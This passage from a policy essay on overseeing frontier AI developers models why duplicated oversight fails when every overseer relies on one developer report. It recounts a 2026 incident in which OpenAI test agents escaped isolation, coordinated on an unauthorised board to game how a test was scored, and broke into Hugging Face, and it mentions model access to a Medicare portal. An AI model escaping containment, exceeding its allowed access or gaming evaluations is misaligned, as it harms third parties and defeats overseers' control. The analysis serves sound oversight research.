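The developer does better to match its rival, whether the rival pauses or continues. If it thinks its rival will pause with probability *q*, pausing is better when 5*q* − 2(1 − *q*) is greater than 3*q*, or when *q* is above one half. Reliable reports on what each company is doing could therefore persuade both to pause without any fine. Anthropic seems to assume a situation like this, since version 3.0 of its policy includes stricter commitments that apply when it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

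Now suppose a developer that continues also wins customers worth 4 from a rival that has paused. The 3 in the bottom row becomes 7, and continuing is better by 2 whatever the rival does. Reports no longer help, and only a penalty greater than 2 would change the decision.

OpenAI's pauses suggest that competition is a weaker excuse than these policies imply. The company stopped some of its most valuable work though no competitor had promised to do the same, probably because another break-in would have harmed it more than a few weeks' delay. Competition is therefore likely to matter most when a danger falls mainly on other people and hasn't yet embarrassed the company. A developer also looks better blaming its rivals for a weakened promise than blaming its own ambitions.

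The evidence is too limited to say how much of the problem comes from competition and how much from weak sanctions, but it gives little support to the idea that having many overseers made the documents thin. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that the largest developers should answer to a government agency with the authority to act on their test results. Unlike another state reporting requirement, such an agency could reduce the fear of pausing alone by holding every large developer to the same rule, and it could deter broken promises with penalties.

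## What extra overseers catch, and how their demands can be coordinated

A single strong agency, such as the one Anthropic proposed in June 2026, would spare developers much repeated reporting, but nobody would be responsible for noticing what the agency missed. Several overseers can correct one another's mistakes if they don't all make the same ones. That is hard to ensure when they all get their information from the company they oversee.

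### The case for duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau opened a 1969 article on redundancy in government with a flight on which something went wrong with the rudder. The pilot landed safely and explained that he had compensated by using other features of the plane. Landau called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and credited this redundancy for its reliability. Administrative reformers usually wanted one office for each task, with no overlap. Landau objected that such a design assumes every office will work perfectly.

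Landau took his mathematics from John von Neumann, who had proved that enough spare parts can make a system more reliable than any of its components. Landau concluded that in government, "arithmetic increases in redundancy" yield "geometric increases in reliability", as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military procurement. Jonathan Bendor's book *Parallel Systems* illustrates this with a car, in a passage reproduced on the blog Farnam Street. If a brake circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits will both fail one time in a hundred, and three will all fail one time in a thousand. Each extra circuit costs about the same and cuts the chance of total brake failure to a tenth of what it was.

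Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, attacked efficiency more directly. Their examples include Chrysler, which stopped keeping a stock of parts to save money. A strike then idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike, because those plants had no parts. They also claimed that NASA virtually guaranteed the loss of Challenger when it made efficiency its standard, but the evidence on that accident does not support so strong a claim.

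Independent experts should first search a plan for the failures that could destroy it, and managers should add spare capacity at those points rather than duplicate everything. A Boeing 747, for example, has three inertial navigation systems but not three of every part. By the same reasoning, several overseers should examine whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, while one office is enough to keep a record of the company's address.

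The legal scholar Colin Scott, in *Accountability in the Regulatory State* (2000), applied the idea to oversight. One of his cases is the privately run prison in Britain. Its director answers to the courts, auditors, an inspectorate and an ombudsman, as the governor of a public prison does, and also to an on-site controller who can penalise breaches of the contract. The controller works beside the director every day and may come to see things the director's way, but Scott expects that one of the other overseers would then notice. Britain's AI Security Institute may face a similar pressure, since it needs developers' goodwill to test their models.

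Scott also takes a more favourable view of conflict than Koppell does. A prison company's managers want the director to save money, and the inspectorate wants him to treat prisoners humanely. Scott thinks the tension between them can produce a prison that spends enough to be humane and no more. If one value is repeatedly overridden, he would weaken the pressures against it as well as strengthen its defenders. His approach depends on the opposing pressures being roughly comparable, and a $1 million fine is a weak counterweight to the revenue from a new model.

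In the late 1990s, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued that when overseers form a hierarchy, nobody checks the one at the top. He preferred to arrange them in a circle, so that each also answers to others. In AI oversight, New York's regulator could then find out that California's had ignored a warning and say so publicly.

These are mostly arguments from principle and analogy. The best direct support is Schillemans's study of nine Dutch agencies, which found that overlap made some overseer more likely to discover unwanted behaviour. The study did not measure how much more likely, which depends on how often the overseers make the same mistakes.

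### When every overseer reads the same document

Suppose that three overseers each look for a problem in a developer's safety work, and that each misses it half the time. If their mistakes are independent, so that a failure by one makes a failure by another no more likely, the chance that all three miss it is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5 per cent.

Now suppose that they all rely on one document written by the developer, which omits the problem 30 per cent of the time. When it does, all three are certain to miss it. When it mentions the problem, they all miss it 12.5 per cent of the time, as before. The chance that nobody notices is therefore

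0.3 + 0.7 × 0.125 = 0.3875, or 38.75 per cent.

| Overseers | All miss it, with independent mistakes | All miss it, reading one document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 65% |
| 2 | 25% | 47.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 38.75% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 30.5% |
| 11 | 0.05% | 30.03% |

Adding eight readers to the first three lowers the figure by less than nine points, and no number of readers can bring it below 30 per cent. Engineers call this a common cause failure. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference presentation, Jones (2025) says such failures typically make up a tenth of the total. When they are significant, he says, having more than two or three identical spare units usually adds little. He recommends components that come from different manufacturers, use different technologies, and don't share a power supply or location. The equivalent for overseers is having different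 sources of information.

The table makes a shared document look slightly worse than it is, because a single overseer who relies on the document misses the problem 65 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the others. But three overseers who each missed it 65 per cent of the time independently would all miss it only 27.5 per cent of the time, well below the 38.75 per cent for three who share the document.

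Replacing the third reader with somebody who tests the model directly considerably lowers the chance that nobody notices the problem. If the tester also misses it half the time, independently of what the document contains, that chance falls to 0.475 × 0.5, or 23.75 per cent. Even a tester who missed the problem 80 per cent of the time would be slightly more useful than a third reader.

A tester's mistakes won't be fully independent of the developer's omissions. Developers probably omit some problems because they are hard to find, and an outsider with less time would struggle to find those too. The calculation fits best when the developer knows about a problem and leaves it out, or hasn't looked for it. Scott warned of a version of this danger, in which hiding information from several overseers could make them all fail at once.

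Overseers may also relax because they expect the others to be watching, as in the volunteer's dilemma. If this leads three independent overseers to each miss the problem 80 per cent of the time, they all miss it 51.2 per cent of the time, and a single attentive overseer would do slightly better. More overseers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly suspects a safe model 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one does so is 27 per cent with three overseers and 69 per cent with eleven. Every false alarm takes up the time of the developer's experts.

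Under the American state laws, most information comes from the developer. Soon after California enacted SB 53, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), which argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Whistleblowers and reporters are at least separate from the developer, but nobody can schedule when they will provide information.

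### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack, and had turned off the safeguards that normally block such activity. Most of the agents ran on a research model that the company had not released. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, recounts that the agents were supposed to be isolated but found a way to communicate. Together they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident and Fortune's coverage give this sequence:

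| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | The public learned that Hugging Face had suffered an intrusion on 11–13 July | Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI learned that its own agents had probably carried it out | Its own inquiries |
| 26 August | The public learned in detail how the agents had organised the attack | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety |

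Until 20 July, every overseer could have questioned OpenAI and received an honest but wrong answer, because the company could not report what it didn't know. An omission from a shared document would likewise mislead all of them at once. The first public warning came from the victim, which didn't need OpenAI's account. Scott observes that redundancy in oversight usually arises from both design and chance, and here it arose mostly by chance.

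METR, an outside investigator, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. An official who received a short incident notice would have learned little of this. METR presumably needed OpenAI's records to learn it, so the investigation was only partly independent. Even so, an investigator who reads the agents' own messages depends much less on the company's judgment than one who reads the company's summary.

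It's doubtful that California's law, the only state law then in force, required OpenAI to report the incident. Nobody appears to have been hurt, so the law would have applied only if the incident counted as deception that undermined OpenAI's monitoring and materially raised catastrophic risk. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests meant to provoke deception might not apply. But OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped, and it's debatable whether agents can undermine monitoring that isn't taking place. If the law did apply, the report was due by 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI traced the attack.

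New York's law would probably not have changed this had it been in force. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a summary on a news blog, that law also covers loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury. A shorter deadline doesn't matter if the event isn't a reportable incident. Because the three laws share so much wording, a break-in that falls outside California's definition is likely to fall outside New York's and Illinois's as well, so the laws themselves have a common cause failure.

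The European Code most plausibly covered the attack, because it requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. If the five days ran from 20 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 25 July. But the European duties mostly concern models on the market, and most of the agents ran on a model that was not on the market. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report.

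The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use might have filled the gap, since California requires them even for unreleased models. They are useful for spotting a pattern over months, but not for stopping an attack in progress. A company also has some freedom to decide whether to include a break-in that hurt nobody in a summary of catastrophic risk.

Australia's government took longer to learn of an incident at Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It heard in September 2026 about access to a Medicare portal that June. None of the seven statutory overseers is Australian, and neither the state laws nor the European Code requires a developer to notify a foreign government when its model enters one of that government's systems. The state definitions probably wouldn't have covered the incident either, unless somebody was hurt.

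A stricter deadline would not necessarily have shortened the wait, because every deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident. If a developer found evidence of a June intrusion only in September, it could report within two days and meet every deadline, but the victim would still have gone uninformed for three months.

Ziosi and colleagues cite models' unauthorised access to outside databases as a danger that has become real. California could treat any unauthorised entry into another organisation's system as a reportable incident, even if no one is injured. A separate duty to tell the victim would be a small burden on the developer and would give overseers a second account, because the victim could compare the developer's version with its own logs.

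### Ways of coordinating the overseers

Scott admits that it's difficult to calculate how much redundancy is enough, or to know when an extra layer should go. Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008), in *Does Public Accountability Work?*, describe four features of an overloaded accountability system:

- it makes extraordinary demands on people's time;
- it applies many contradictory criteria;
- it sets standards far beyond good practice;
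- its standards encourage evasion, or the pursuit of the measure instead of the goal.

Frontier developers face the first problem mainly in the days after an accident. They face little of the second, because most of their legal duties are compatible, and little of the third, because leading companies were already doing much of what the states require. The fourth is more serious, since a company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to keep them vague. Coordination among overseers can relieve the time pressure, but it can't do much about vague promises, which would be a problem even with a single overseer.

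| Remedy | How it works | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence clause | A developer follows a federal rule in place of the matching state rule | In all three state laws, but Congress has passed no frontier AI statute for them to recognise |
| Shared filing channel | States pass confidential reports to each other through one platform | A proposal |
| Lead overseer | One body deals with the developer on behalf of the others | The AI Office comes close within the EU; the American states have none |
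| Division of topics | Each overseer examines different dangers | No formal agreement; some specialisation has happened anyway |
| Federal pre-emption | Congress overrides state laws | Draft bills only |

**Equivalence clauses.** All three laws let a state agency designate a federal law, regulation or piece of guidance as an acceptable substitute for a state duty. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), the federal requirement generally has to be substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer can file a declaration to use the federal standard, and the state then treats the developer as compliant for as long as it meets that standard.

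California and New York have clauses that let federal requirements replace their own, but only for reports of critical safety incidents. Illinois's clause also covers the safety framework and the independent audit. A developer could therefore use one federal incident report in all three states, but a federal framework could replace only the one Illinois requires. The clauses apply only to federal rules, so California can't use its clause to accept a report that a developer has already sent to New York or Brussels, even though no suitable federal report exists.

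These clauses have the advantage of reducing the number of reports without reducing the number of enforcers. A developer that relies on a federal standard and then breaks it has violated state law, so three Attorneys General could still sue. The main drawback is that a state may have to enforce a duty without seeing the evidence, unless it arranges to receive a copy of the federal report. Officials would also have to judge whether a federal standard is equivalent, and could come under pressure to approve a weak one.

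Morrison Foerster notes that accepting equivalent federal compliance also gives a state a better argument that its law can coexist with a later federal one. Courts may have to decide that question if the federal law doesn't say whether it overrides state law.

Narayan proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential AI safety reports with other states. New York could do this without new legislation. The main effect would be to inform states that have no frontier AI law. Sharing reports would not by itself reduce developers' work, because California and Illinois would still require their own filings unless they agreed to accept New York's.

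In an emergency, sharing would let officials read the same report before contacting the company, then send one list of questions instead of three. But a platform holding every state's reports would be an attractive target for thieves, and a single breach could expose them all. Separate channels also provide a backup when one is down, as GAO auditors noted about cyberattack reporting.

Overseers can coordinate their demands by having one of them take the lead, as European data protection law does. A company that handles personal data in several EU countries deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main establishment. Authorities elsewhere can object to that authority's draft decisions, and a board representing all of them settles disputes. Under a similar American AI law, one state might receive the reports and question the developer, and the other states could object.

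Appointing a lead overseer would make clear whose job it was to inspect, so no agency would be tempted to leave it to another. The lead could also employ specialists that a small state office could not afford. But oversight would then depend on how well the lead did its job. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish data protection authority takes the lead on them, and critics have often accused it of acting slowly. AI developers would similarly have reason to prefer a lenient state if their location determined the lead overseer. Lawmakers could avoid this by rotating the role or giving it to the state with the largest technical staff.

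Overseers could divide topics among themselves. California might examine biological weapons, New York cyberattacks, and Illinois loss of control, while the AI Office concentrated on manipulation. Each would develop expertise in its topic, and the developer's biologists would answer one set of questions instead of four. Something like this has already begun in Washington, where a 2026 executive order asks companies to share models with the government for cybersecurity testing before release, Mondaq reports.

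If overseers divide the topics among themselves, they lose the redundancy of having several readers on each topic. In the earlier calculation, three readers of the same document all missed a problem 38.75 per cent of the time. If each covered a third of the topics, only one reader would look for any given problem, and that reader would miss it 65 per cent of the time. A specialist should do better than a generalist, but to match the three readers together, the specialist would have to miss only one in eight of the problems that the document mentions, instead of one in two.

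Some problems also span several topics. The attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack, a loss of control and a failure of test design, and a specialist in each might reasonably have left it to the others. Landau and Chisholm's advice about critical points suggests a compromise in which overseers divide the lesser topics among themselves and overlap on the few dangers that could kill many people.

The draft Great American AI Act would pre-empt certain state duties for three years, replacing them with similar federal ones, though according to Mondaq it would leave much of the states' other AI legislation in place. This would spare developers most of the repeated state filings, but not the European ones. Congress has not passed the draft, and the bill that Lori Trahan is now reworking would set only a national minimum.

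A federal standard could improve on the states' if it included independent testing and a well-staffed regulator. If it copied California's law, it would also lack verification, and no state could correct this for three years. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that a possible federal bill is already drawing on the core elements of state and international rules, mainly the publication and use of safety frameworks, which developers write.

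Pre-emption would also stop states from testing different rules. Illinois's audit and the reviews proposed in Massachusetts would show whether outside examiners find problems that company reports leave out, but only if these checks operate for long enough. A national minimum would let these experiments continue, but it would reduce developers' compliance burden less than full pre-emption, since they would still have to meet every stricter state law.

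### One report or several

Equivalence clauses, shared channels and federal pre-emption all lead towards a single report that every overseer accepts. A single report saves the most time for the experts who understand a model, but it also makes every overseer depend on the same account.

The invented time budget used earlier illustrates the size of the trade-off. Experts needed 20 hours to establish the facts and three hours to write each report. If three overseers asked such different questions that the experts had to establish the facts again each time, the reports would take 69 hours. One form shared by all three would take 23 hours.

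Suppose that each version of the report omits a given problem 30 per cent of the time. If the three separate reports omit it independently, all three overseers miss it 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 38.75 per cent for the common form. The 46 extra hours would reduce the chance that all three miss it by about 11 percentage points at best. That could happen if one overseer's unusual question led the experts to check something they would otherwise have left out. But if the company doesn't know about the problem, all three reports will omit it, and the extra hours won't make the overseers more likely to catch it.

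Independent access to the model is a better use of the time. Suppose that the three overseers use a common form and an outside tester also examines the model, again missing half of the problems independently. The chance that everyone misses a given problem falls to 19.4 per cent. Even if the company's experts spent 20 hours helping the tester, the total would be 43 hours, compared with 69 for three separate reports. On these numbers, a common form with one independent test takes less time and finds more. The result depends on the tester being free to choose what to examine, because a tester who runs only the tests that the company suggests is closer to a fourth reader of the same form.

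Access to the model also doesn't reveal every kind of problem. A tester who had examined OpenAI's research model in June might have found that it was good at hacking, but only someone able to inspect the test environment could have found that agents in supposedly separate compartments had a way to communicate. Overseers therefore need some access to records of how a company uses its models internally, or an examiner who has that access. Among the states, Illinois's auditors will come closest to having it.

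Of the eleven bodies that deal with a large American developer, only the AI Office has an explicit power to test a model without the developer's consent. That power mostly covers models on the European market, so it probably would not have applied to the research model behind most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.
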